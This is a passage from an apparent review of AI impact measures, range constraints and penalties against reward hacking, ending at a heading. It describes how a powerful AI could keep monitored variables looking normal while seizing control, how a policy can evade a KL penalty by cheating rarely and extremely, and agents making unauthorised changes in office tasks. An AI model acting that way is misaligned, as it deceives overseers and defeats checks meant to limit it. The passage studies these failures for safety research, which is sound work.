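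4. **Compare the two worlds.** The impact R is the largest difference in probability for any one cell. If V_w is the combination of bins that world w falls into, then

> R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

5. **Subtract the impact from the goal.** The AI maximises U = u − μR, where u measures success at its task and μ is the weight on impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein picture the result as a box in a space with one dimension per variable. The box surrounds the point that represents the world without the AI, and the AI has to manoeuvre inside it. They hope the whole box lies within the safe zone.

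The AI uses its own estimates of these variables, so no one has to measure them all, and rough definitions are enough. For instance, the stock exchange figure could be whatever signal comes out of a particular wire. The method also ignores effects the AI can't foresee. If the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then decides a very close election, the consequences may be large, but it couldn't have predicted who would win, so its estimated probabilities barely change.

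This list has a different purpose from the one in the range proposal. Few people care about Io's rotation, but an AI that gained great power would probably disturb some variables, and a longer, more varied list is more likely to include one of them. A list of only valued variables and similar ones would give less warning, which is a reason to add some free variables.

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that even this list could fail against an extremely powerful AI, which could take control of the world and set every listed variable to any value. The readings could then all look normal even though people no longer controlled the world. The method therefore has to catch the AI before it begins sweeping changes, so the bounds must apply while the AI is still gaining the power to adjust the readings, as well as to the final state of its plan.

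The formula for R can also miss large changes when there are many cells. Suppose 100 variables have ten bins each, and without the AI every cell has the same probability, 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The AI then confines every variable to its top five bins. Each cell that remains possible now has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰, so R is still practically zero, although the AI has changed the behaviour of every variable. Adding up the differences over all cells would reveal the change. Armstrong and Levinstein present the formula as one option and mention that softer versions could also work.

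Naiff and Goel describe a version that avoids this problem by comparing the variables themselves. It measures impact as the expected size of the largest gap between any variable and its baseline value. Without uncertainty, limiting this gap is the same as giving each variable a range centred on its baseline.

Someone still has to choose a suitable scale for each variable. Naiff and Goel repeat an example from Armstrong in which an AI learns that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, enough to shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. They conclude that any useful measure of impact depends on what people care about.

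### Many bounds at once

A range that works for one variable can be useless when the AI must keep many variables in range together. If 100 independent variables are each within their range 95 per cent of the time, all of them are in range at once only 0.95¹⁰⁰ of the time, or 0.6 per cent. On average, five are outside. Ordinary conditions would therefore break a strict rule that every variable must be in range, and would do so more than 99 per cent of the time. The AI would then either have no permitted action or have to push the stray variables back, which is interference again.

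Wider ranges would help keep all the variables in range at once. For all 100 variables to be in range 95 per cent of the time, each must be in range 99.95 per cent of the time. If the variables follow a normal distribution, each range must extend about 3.5 standard deviations either side of the average, instead of about 2. For twenty billion variables, it must extend about 7 standard deviations.

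This increase is modest only because extreme values are so rare in a normal distribution. They are much more common in variables such as stock market movements and deaths from epidemics, so those would need far wider ranges. With twenty billion variables, each could leave its range only about once in 390 billion observations, and nobody has enough data to set such a bound reliably.

The proposal could instead allow the AI a set number of breaches. By chance, more than ten of the 100 variables would be out of range only about 1 per cent of the time, so an eleventh breach would be a reasonable trigger for an alarm. But the AI could then push any ten variables without limit.

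A better solution is to hold the AI responsible only for the difference it makes. If a variable has a 5 per cent chance of leaving its range anyway, a plan that leaves the chance at 5 per cent is acceptable. Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison follows this principle, so it doesn't penalise an AI for ordinary variation in the world. The AI then needs a good forecast of what would happen without it, because errors in that forecast can make a plan look more or less dangerous than it is.

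Real variables are also not independent. When they rise and fall together, they are all in range more often than 0.6 per cent of the time, and how they move together is useful evidence of what is normal.

Armstrong and Levinstein see an advantage in having many constraints, since each new one makes it harder for the AI to find a harmful plan that satisfies them all. But each added constraint also makes useful plans harder to find.

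### Hard bounds and graded penalties

A hard bound can't take into account how much people would gain by crossing it. Krakovna and colleagues compare an agent that breaks a vase to take a shortcut with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both actions are irreversible, so a rule that the starting state must remain reachable would forbid the omelette, however much someone wanted it. A penalty can be larger than the small gain from the shortcut but smaller than the large gain from the omelette.

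The same flexibility means that a large enough reward can justify any amount of damage. Armstrong and Levinstein respond by limiting how much the AI can gain from its task. Suppose u is always between 0 and 1. Doing nothing has no impact and scores at least 0, while any plan with an impact above 1/μ scores below 0, so the AI will never choose such a plan. Together, the penalty and the limited reward put a hard cap on total impact, although the AI can still choose how to distribute that impact.

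Range constraints are also vulnerable to measurement error. If the AI pushes a variable to the edge of its range, as in the recommender example, a slight error can mean that the variable is actually outside it. A penalty that begins inside the range and rises towards the bound would leave some room for error.

Someone has to choose the weight of the penalty, μ. The obvious method is to start with μ so large that the AI does nothing, then reduce it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might do nothing for a million small reductions and become dangerous after the next one. There may be no safe setting, because even the news that the AI had done something could affect the world.

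Early experiments also found that too large a weight leads to inaction. *Conservative Agency* tested a penalty called *attainable utility preservation*, which measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Turner and colleagues generated these goals at random, 30 by default, and tested the agents in five small grids where they had to avoid harms such as pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling an off-switch.

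The full method passed all five tests, and as few as five random goals were enough to pass one of them. Every variant with a different baseline or measure of change failed at least one. In these grids, the agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal but lost λ points, where λ is the weight of the penalty, so it never went to the goal if λ was above 1.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent had to build or remove certain patterns, and its side effects were the changes it caused to green cells, which did not count towards its reward. In a version where new cells appeared at random, an agent using the method earned 111 per cent of the reward of an agent with no penalty and caused 39 per cent of the side effects. An agent penalised for any difference from the starting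 state usually earned nothing.

However, in two of the three versions without random new cells, the simple penalty prevented side effects better, though it earned less reward. The starting state is a better baseline when little changes by itself. In one version, the experimenters also raised the weight on attainable utility, and the agent eventually stopped moving.

These experiments from 2018 to 2020 used simulated worlds much simpler than the real one. More recently, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the attainable utility penalty for language-model agents. They raise the penalty's weight after a harmful outcome and lower it after a safe one, so that the long-run rate of harm stays below a chosen target. This avoids having to guess the right weight in advance, but it isn't suitable for harms that must never happen.

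### Averages and individuals

A variable can stay in range while individuals suffer badly. Suppose 100 hospital patients each wait four hours. If the AI makes 99 of them wait three hours and the last wait 103, the average is still four. Or suppose 8,000 people die each year in a city. If the deaths are independent, chance alone can easily change the total by 100 from one year to the next, so a plan that killed 50 people would usually leave the total within its range.

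The same problem occurs in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, but Alice has sent two with the same subject. If the agent guesses, it may forward the wrong one, and the number of emails sent would still look normal.

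In 15.2 per cent of runs, the agent made at least one change that the user hadn't authorised. When the testers left out the deliberately ambiguous tasks, this still happened in 4.1 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. They could detect these errors because they had specified the permitted changes for every task, which is the kind of work the range proposal is meant to avoid.

More detailed variables would help, such as the longest wait as well as the average. At the extreme, each person would have their own bounds. Naiff and Goel similarly suggest that when people disagree about what counts as a large impact, an act should be treated as high-impact if it is so for anyone. But in a city of a million people, someone falls ill or loses a job every day, so some people's bounds would always be broken. The AI would have to work out, for each person, which harms it had caused and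 which would have happened anyway.

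## Keeping combinations of features familiar

Range constraints check one variable at a time, so they can't detect an abnormal combination of normal values. Suppose a hospital admits 500 patients in an average week and its nurses work 10,000 hours. The standard deviations are 50 patients and 1,000 hours, and each range extends two standard deviations either side of the average. An AI told to cut costs could admit 600 patients and schedule only 8,000 hours of nursing. Both figures are within their ranges, but each patient gets about 13 hours of care instead of the usual 20.

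The hospital's records would reveal the problem, because busy weeks usually have more nursing hours. Suppose the correlation between the two is 0.9, where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall in exact proportion. Write z₁ and z₂ for the number of standard deviations by which patients and nursing hours differ from their averages, and ρ for the correlation. A standard measure of how unusual the pair is, the *Mahalanobis distance*, is

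> d = √[(z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)].

In a week with 600 patients and 12,000 hours, both variables are two standard deviations above their means and d is about 2.1. In the week with 600 patients and 8,000 hours, the number of patients is high but the number of hours is low, and d is about 8.9. If the two variables follow a joint normal distribution, 12 per cent of weeks are at least as unusual as the first, but fewer than one in 200 quadrillion are at least as unusual as the second.

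The contrast is so large because strongly correlated variables usually move together. With a correlation of 0.9, the difference z₁ − z₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so a difference of 4 is about nine standard deviations.

An AI could therefore keep d below a limit. This would also help with the earlier problem that 100 variables are almost never all in range at once, because engineers can choose a limit that 95 per cent of ordinary states satisfy, however many variables there are. But a single limit lets the AI move one variable far from its average if it keeps the others close to theirs. For 100 independent, normally distributed variables, the limit would be about 11, so an AI that held 99 of them exactly at their averages could push the last one 11 standard deviations from its average. No ordinary state has 99 variables exactly at their averages, but holding them there only lowers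 d. So the AI would need to keep each variable within its own range as well as keep d below the limit.

It would also need a lot of data. The number of pairs grows from 4,950 for a hundred variables to about 500 billion for a million. If there are fewer observations than variables, some combinations won't have varied at all in the records, and the slightest change in them is infinitely unusual under the formula. Correlations also describe only straight-line relationships between pairs, so they can miss a danger that arises when three things happen together.

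### Scalpel, laser or acid

In 2020 Armstrong explored the same idea in a thought experiment about an AI that has to cure cancer. The AI has seen examples of surgeons cutting out growths, each scored roughly by how many cancerous cells remained. It can now operate with a scalpel, remove the growths much more effectively with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid.

If the AI imitated the surgeons, it would use the scalpel. This is safe, but the AI could do little better than combine the best parts of the operations it had seen. Acid and lasers both remove the cancer more thoroughly than the scalpel, and neither appears in the examples, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the laser to acid.

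Armstrong suggests that the AI should look at what happened to the patients afterwards. Patients whose operations scored well might be more likely to survive the operation, live for some years, thank the surgeon, pay more tax, develop dementia and complain about pain. Some of these features are good in themselves. Tax and dementia are on the list because people who live longer pay more tax over their lives and are more likely to develop dementia. Complaints about pain are included because patients who hear that their operation failed complain about other things instead.

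He calls this pattern the "web of connotations" around successful surgery. The AI should maximise its score while keeping the *feature distribution*, meaning how often each feature occurs and which ones occur together, close to the pattern in the records. This rules out dissolving the patient in acid, because the patient would then not survive, thank anyone or pay tax. The AI doesn't need to distinguish features that matter in themselves, such as survival, from those that don't, such as paying tax. Any feature that depends on the patient being alive helps to exclude acid.

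The same rule also preserves the bad features. An AI that used the laser would hurt patients to keep pain at its usual level, avoid reducing the risk of dementia, and prod patients to thank it and fill out their tax returns. If the penalty for departing from the pattern were too strong, the AI would go back to the scalpel.

The frequencies alone don't indicate whether a change is harmful or beneficial. Suppose 95 per cent of patients in the records survived and 95 per cent complained of pain. Killing every patient would reduce the survival figure to zero, just as preventing all pain would reduce the pain figure to zero. Killing them disrupts the pattern more only because it also changes other features.

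Keeping combinations of features familiar has another weakness. Patients' thanks stop being evidence of a good operation once the AI prods patients for them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *metric manipulation* and compare it to a teacher changing students' grades, which does nothing for their learning. An AI that can produce each expected feature separately could keep the combination intact even after it no longer indicated a good operation.

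### Permission to ignore a feature

To let the AI reduce pain below its usual level, Armstrong would ask people which features they care about. People could tell the AI that it may ignore or minimise a feature, or they could describe a hypothetical operation that is better than any in the records, with no cancer, no pain, a quick discharge and a low cost.

Armstrong's AI would still stop reducing pain once doing so started to break up the familiar combination of features. Being free of pain usually goes with other signs of a good life, and these would disappear if the AI kept patients drugged and cheerful at every moment. Each permission therefore exempts one feature while the others continue to restrict the AI.

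The repair depends on people answering well. Armstrong points out that a capable AI may find options nobody else would have thought of, and that people will more often choose the ones it describes attractively. This creates pressure towards seductive descriptions even if the AI doesn't plan to mislead anyone. He proposes that the AI treat people's answers as noisy, biased evidence and begin with small changes.

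He compares his method with the quantiliser, which might choose at random from the top 1 per cent of the plans that human surgeons would make. If one human plan in 10,000 is disastrous, at most one in 100 of the top 1 per cent can be, even if every disastrous plan gets a high score. Choosing from the top 0.01 per cent would remove this protection, since all of those plans could be disastrous.

Armstrong objects that there is no obvious percentage to choose. He says people would be "flying blind" when estimating how far the AI can push the proxy before the results become harmful. He thinks a distribution of outcomes is easier to calibrate because people can give feedback on it. This is plausible, since a patient can say whether pain matters but not which percentage of plans is safe. However, his method still requires someone to choose a number for how heavily to penalise departures from the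 pattern, and it lacks the quantiliser's guarantee.

### Distance from a reference policy

Machine learning researchers have tested a related method on real systems. They start with a *reference policy*, a known and acceptable way of behaving, and train a new policy to maximise

> proxy reward − β × distance from the reference policy,

where β is again the weight of the penalty. Developers of chatbots commonly use this in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to score highly on it. The reward model is the proxy, and the chatbot before this stage is the reference policy.

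The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If P(x) is the probability of action x under the new policy and Q(x) is its probability under the reference policy, then

> KL = Σ P(x) log[P(x) ÷ Q(x)].

An alternative is the *chi-squared divergence*, χ² = Σ P(x)² ÷ Q(x) − 1, which penalises rare events far more than the KL divergence does. Suppose the reference policy does something once in a million times and the new policy does it 1 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is about 0.08 and the chi-squared divergence is about 100. If the reference policy did it once in a trillion times, the KL divergence would rise to just 0.22 and the chi-squared divergence to 100 million.

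The distance can compare actions or the situations they lead to, and this choice also matters. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows the difference with a simulated diabetes patient. The new policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy, so its individual actions look similar, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions reflects only the small changes in dose. The abnormal glucose levels are also reflected in a penalty on the policy's *occupancy measure*, which records how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there.

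### A guarantee and its conditions

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward in the states and actions that the reference policy produces. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. But a policy that controls a few autonomous cars can raise the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flows freely while other drivers wait indefinitely.

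Let P now stand for the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, and T for its gain in true reward, both in standard deviations measured under the reference policy. The central theorem is that

> T ≥ (P − √[(1 − r²) × χ²]) ÷ r,

where χ² compares the two policies' occupancy measures. Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the formula gives −0.25, so the policy might be worse than the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can provide a similar guarantee.

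The theorem applies only if the new policy never does anything that the reference policy would never do. It also doesn't guarantee that an improvement exists. In practice, it can be used as a check, because if the right-hand side is above zero, true reward must have risen. The check requires knowing r, which takes information about the true reward.

They tested the penalties in five environments:

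- **Traffic.** The proxy is average speed and the true reward is short total commuting time.
- **Pandemic.** The policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost of its decisions.
- **Glucose.** The policy administers insulin. The true reward measures the patient's health, but the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin.
- **Chatbot.** A small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
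- **Tomatoes.** A robot waters plants in a small grid. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from which every plant appears to be watered.

The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
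|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The two kinds of distance are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, so the chatbot's two penalised results differ only in the formula used. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the distinction to matter more once developers trained language models to use tools and hold longer conversations.

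Without a penalty, every policy did worse than its reference policy. The occupancy penalty prevented this in all five environments, and in the glucose simulation it achieved 86 per cent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11 per cent. That case most resembles the problem of unstated objectives, because the proxy leaves out political costs, which people care about. The penalty kept the policy from becoming much worse, but it couldn't supply the missing information.

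These results are also somewhat flattering, because the experimenters used the true reward, which developers usually can't measure, to pick the best penalty strength.

### When rare errors dominate

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely. In the paper, the proxy is U = V + X, where V is what people want and X is the proxy's error. The result depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the errors get larger.

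Suppose the chance that the reference policy produces an answer with a proxy reward above t is 1/t³. A new policy could produce such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behave as before. This adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward. If t is 1,000, the KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.15. If t is a million, it falls to about 0.0003, because the policy cheats only once in 100,000 answers. The policy can keep the gain in proxy reward while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero by cheating more rarely and more extremely.

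Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed score with a finite average, a policy can reach any average proxy reward in this way. If V is light-tailed, the average quality of the policy's answers approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. The weakness is in the KL formula, so it remains when the penalty applies to occupancy.

In this example, a chi-squared penalty would catch the cheating, since the divergence is roughly 100t and grows as the cheating becomes more extreme. But it would fail for heavier tails. If the chance of a score above t were 1/t^1.5, the divergence would be about 100/√t, which also shrinks towards zero. The score would then have an infinite standard deviation, so the guarantee from *Correlated Proxies* wouldn't apply.

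By contrast, when V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the best policy's average V increases without limit as the penalty is relaxed. This extends the result in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, which considered selecting high scores without a penalty.

To see which case applies to language models, Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test of Starling on random text was ambiguous.

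They also searched for text that Starling would score unusually highly. The best example they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chatbot was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. If the chatbot used it 1 per cent of the time, the average score would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Selecting the chatbot's better answers would raise the average far more at the same divergence. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so they couldn't rule out more damaging examples.

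Light tails don't guarantee that strong selection improves quality, because error and quality may not be independent. A reward model might score excellent and terrible answers exactly but make large random errors on mediocre ones. Its errors would average zero at every level of quality, but the very highest scores would still go mostly to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so strong selection would produce mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw quality fall under heavy optimisation even though reward models appear light-tailed. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain the success of training from human feedback.

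Capping the reward would prevent the most extreme failures, but it can introduce a new error. For instance, a stock-trading AI with a capped reward would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

### Planning for the worst reward

The most recent work in this line doesn't rely on a single proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy under the reference policy. They train the AI to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In the notation above, this maximises

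> rP − √[(1 − r²) × (χ² − P²)].

This is also a lower bound on the gain in true reward, and it is tighter than the earlier one. When r is 0.8 and both P and χ² are 1, it guarantees a gain of 0.8 standard deviations instead of 0.5. The improvement comes from subtracting P² from χ², so changes in behaviour that raise the proxy incur a smaller penalty than changes that don't.

Liu and colleagues also found a practical flaw in the earlier method. Nobody can calculate occupancy directly in a complex environment, so both groups train a second network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state than the reference policy does. In the original version this network had too little training, and the AI still entered some states that the reference policy never reached. More training greatly reduced this. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the network detected no such states,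 but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed them.

In the same five settings, the new method gave better results than the earlier one under the worst-case reward, as expected of a method that optimises for that case, and remained competitive under the true reward. In the chatbot test, a model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy and one with 8 billion served as the true reward. Another defence, which combines several reward models, produced only a limited gain over the reference policy and did worse than the new method in the worst case.

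Choosing the strength of the penalty is still a problem. Liu and colleagues searched over values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This method avoids using the true reward, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r yet. For language models, both groups' evidence also comes from a larger reward model rather than from people. Laidlaw and colleagues found that even the larger model could be hacked with enough optimisation.

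### Familiar methods and familiar outcomes

All these penalties would be a problem for Armstrong's surgeon. If the reference policy is a human surgeon who has only ever used a scalpel, laser surgery and acid have zero probability, so the chi-squared divergence is infinite for both. In the worst-case method, any reward function is possible in states the reference policy never visits, so the AI has to assume that lasers could be arbitrarily bad. A penalty on unfamiliar behaviour therefore protects patients from acid but also denies them a better treatment.

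Armstrong's version measures distance between outcomes, so it can accept a new method that leaves patients in a familiar condition. The range proposal has the same advantage, but the theorems no longer apply, because they depend on the AI staying with behaviour for which the proxy is known to be informative. The AI also has to predict the outcomes of a method nobody has tried, and it can compare only the features it records.

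Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that relying on the wrong features is risky. In one version of their method, the AI assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It first rescales and combines these features so that they are uncorrelated, much as the Mahalanobis distance allows for the correlation between patients and nursing hours. This version did best when the worst-case reward used the same features as the proxy. Its performance declined when the worst-case reward instead used features from the true objective, some of which the AI had not seen in training. The version that made no assumption about features lost very little from the same change.

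## How an AI could learn which variables people care about

In most of the examples so far, people supplied the variables and the AI only had to keep them in range. Premise 3 also requires the AI to find out for itself which variables people care about.

The AI only needs to learn whether people care about each variable. It doesn't have to know how much they care, or whether they want more or less of the variable, because a range constraint has bounds on both sides. For 1,000 variables, it needs 1,000 yes-or-no answers. A full account of human values would need at least a weight for each variable. If the value of one variable can depend on the level of another, the account would also have to cover up to 499,500 pairs.

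Weights alone may not be much harder to learn, though. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) tested ways of questioning people about a decision problem with 50 reward parameters. The best method needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a provably optimal plan, and fewer than 50 to find a nearly optimal one. Asking once about each parameter, to learn whether it mattered, would have taken 50 questions. A better reason to prefer a list is that its entries stay correct in more situations. How many minutes a passenger would give up for a smoother ride depends on how late they are, but they never want to be injured.

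### How much the AI has to know about values

Armstrong doubts that the smaller task requires learning much less about human preferences. He argues that to make someone a cup of tea safely, a powerful AI would have to learn which trade-offs are acceptable along the way, and that by then it would have little left to learn about those preferences.

Another researcher replied by comparing two requests that Alice might make of a personal assistant. She could ask for as much help as possible, so long as the assistant avoids anything she would find catastrophically bad and does nothing when in doubt. Or she could ask the assistant to turn her preferences into a utility function and maximize it in every situation, however bizarre. The first request seems manageable, because the assistant can watch Alice, ask her questions, and act only when several independent kinds of evidence suggest that she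 wouldn't mind. The second is much harder, and a mistake in the utility function is far more likely to end in catastrophe.

According to the reply, developers also need not spend an extra unit of effort on each extra thing Alice cares about. An AI that watched enough videos could form a general concept of what people widely regard as uncontroversial. Its developers would then need to tie its motivation only to that concept, however complicated the norms behind it were. Such an AI could avoid even borderline cases.

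The argument is plausible, but it supports a more cautious design than the range proposal. Like Zhang and colleagues' robot, Alice's assistant leaves alone anything it is unsure about, whereas an AI following the range proposal protects only what is on the list. According to the reply itself, people would also have to keep an AI like the assistant away from jobs where doing nothing is dangerous, such as running the electric grid.

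Turner, who helped develop the attainable utility penalty, has suggested with low confidence that an impact measure can have only two of three properties: allowing large effects, working without a given *ontology* (a set of concepts for describing the world), and assuming little or nothing about human values. His own penalty doesn't allow large effects. The range proposal is supposed to allow them while using little information about values, so if Turner is right, someone has to supply the ontology. Asking people yes-or-no questions about what they care about takes little effort only once the AI has the right variables to ask about.

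### Inference from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Many versions assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features,

> R(s, a) = α₁Φ₁(s, a) + … + α_dΦ_d(s, a),

where s is the situation, a is the action, each Φ is a feature such as travel time, and each α is that feature's weight. The range proposal only needs to know which weights differ from zero.

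People don't always choose the best option, so a common model makes the probability of a course of action proportional to e^R. Suppose drivers can reach the airport in 30 minutes, or in 25 if they drive past a school. From their other choices, the AI has learned that each minute has a weight of −0.2. If drivers cared only about time, the model predicts that 27 per cent would take the slower road. If 90 per cent take it, they must also care about something to do with the school. The weight of that variable is about −3.2, so drivers avoid the school as if passing it added 16 minutes to the trip.

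Weak preferences are much harder to detect. If the school's weight were −0.1, 29 per cent of drivers would take the slower road, and the AI would need about 4,000 trips to have a good chance of telling this apart from 27 per cent. The AI can't safely ignore such a variable, because its weight could be much larger at the extremes than under ordinary conditions. For example, people may hardly notice something while it is plentiful but suffer badly when it runs out.

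Many different rewards can also explain the same behaviour. If every weight is zero, for example, all actions earn the same reward, so the reward fits any behaviour. Algorithms therefore need a rule for choosing between explanations, and they often use one that favours *sparse* explanations, in which most weights are zero. Armstrong thinks this is the wrong rule here, because attending to too few objectives is part of what makes optimisers dangerous. He would prefer to estimate how complex human preferences are and aim for a reward of roughly that complexity, though he admits this would be very hard to estimate.

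In his plan, the stated objectives restrict the possible weights, and the AI infers the unstated objectives from what people do. Free variables keep a weight of zero. In the airport example, people state travel time as an objective, and the AI learns that they also care about the school by watching what they do.

The AI can miss an unstated objective, especially if that objective never varied in the examples. It can also mistake a free variable for an unstated objective, which is a *false positive*. Entropy and carbon dioxide both increase during every successful trip to the airport, so an AI that looks for what successful trips have in common might conclude that drivers want more of both.

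Armstrong proposes including examples of trips that went badly. Entropy and carbon dioxide also increase when the driver crashes, so the AI can learn that these variables don't distinguish good trips from bad ones. The AI also needs some indication of how bad each trip was. A driver who crashed made a mistake but wasn't trying to kill the passengers, so an AI that treated the crash as the worst possible trip would misjudge what the driver wanted.

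Bad examples help the AI rule out a variable people don't care about only if that variable behaves the same way in the good and bad examples. For example, if many of the bad trips involved traffic jams, carbon dioxide would be higher on those trips, and the AI might conclude that drivers object to carbon dioxide itself.

False positives do less harm in a range constraint than in a reward. An AI rewarded for carbon dioxide would produce as much as possible, while an AI with emissions on its list would only keep them at their usual level. The second AI could still be a nuisance, for example by refusing to use an electric car because the trip's emissions would be below the lower bound.

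Armstrong would rather have too many inferred objectives than too few. People's behaviour reflects biases and mistakes as well as preferences, so a longer list will contain some biases. He expects most of these to be minor, because people would have told the AI about the major ones. But people have very likely forgotten to mention something they would badly miss.

His argument works well for a weighted sum, where one unnecessary term usually changes the total only a little. It is weaker for hard bounds, because one unnecessary bound can exclude the best plan, and BCOOLER's engineers found that several together can exclude every plan. A long list is therefore a better starting point if people can remove entries from it.

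### Inference from the state of the world

An AI may be able to learn what people care about before it has seen anyone act. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that a robot usually arrives in a place that people have already arranged to suit themselves. In the paper's example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the same room without breaking the vase, so she has probably been avoiding it.

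Suppose she has crossed the room ten times, each time choosing between two equally quick paths, one of which would have broken the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, the chance that it would survive all ten trips is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. If she cared enough to avoid breaking it 99 per cent of the time, the chance is 90 per cent. A robot that began by treating these two possibilities as equally likely should, after seeing the vase intact, be 99.9 per cent sure that she cares.

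This works only when actions leave traces. In Alice's room, the carpet looks the same whether or not she has walked on it, so the robot can't tell if she minds. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a room where one of two routes to the goal crosses a pristine carpet, so the robot can infer that people have deliberately kept off it.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm considers every sequence of actions that could have led to the present state s₀. For any set of weights θ that Alice might have, it calculates

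> p(s₀ | θ) = the sum of the probabilities, given θ, of all histories that end in s₀,

and it searches for weights that make the present state likely. The robot then adds this inferred reward to the one that Alice stated.

They compared the algorithm with three alternatives in small simulated worlds. One agent followed only the stated reward, another was also penalized for any change in the features, and a third used relative reachability with a baseline of doing nothing.

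| World | Stated reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase in the robot's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A fragile toy train that moves by itself | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A train that needs a battery, with the train in the stated reward | Succeeds | Only with a weak penalty | Only with a weak penalty | Succeeds |
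| The same train, left out of the stated reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A vase that Alice never had to avoid | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train is the best test of whether an AI could list the variables people care about. The train's location changes constantly, and the agent penalized for any change immediately broke the train to keep it in place. The inference algorithm gave a negative weight to a broken train and no weight to any location, so it correctly distinguished a variable people value from one that can change freely.

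In the battery worlds, the algorithm produced a false positive. There were two batteries at first, and now there is one and the train is running. This would happen if Alice wanted the train to run or if she wanted to get rid of batteries, so the algorithm inferred both preferences. The mistake did no harm, because either preference is a reason to put the last battery in the train. But if the number of batteries were on the list of constrained variables, with a range of one to two, the robot could never use the last one, and the train would stop.

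The algorithm failed with the last vase because Alice's route had never taken her near it, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. The algorithm succeeded when the experimenters didn't tell the robot where Alice had started. The robot then had to consider starting points she hadn't used, from which her shortest path would have broken the vase, so it took the intact vase as evidence that she cared about it.

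The robot must also assume how long Alice has been active. If it overestimates this, it becomes worse at inferring her tasks, because it concludes that someone who has picked only two apples in 100 steps can't want apples very much. But it still learns what to leave alone, since a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence that it should be left intact. A list of range constraints requires only knowing what to leave alone.

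The experiments relied on hand-coded features and a complete model of how each world works. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with trained neural networks. Given a single state from a physics simulator, their algorithm could reproduce the skill that had led to it. This suggests the approach can work beyond small grids, although copying a skill is different from noticing what people would mind losing.

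A more basic limit is that the algorithm can infer from the state of the world only those preferences that people have acted on. Everyone needs the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but it does so in spite of human action, so the algorithm would not infer that anyone cares. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor problem for household robots but say it may become important for more capable systems. It is a serious problem for the range proposal, because the AIs that need a bound on oxygen levels are the ones capable of affecting the atmosphere.

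### Asking

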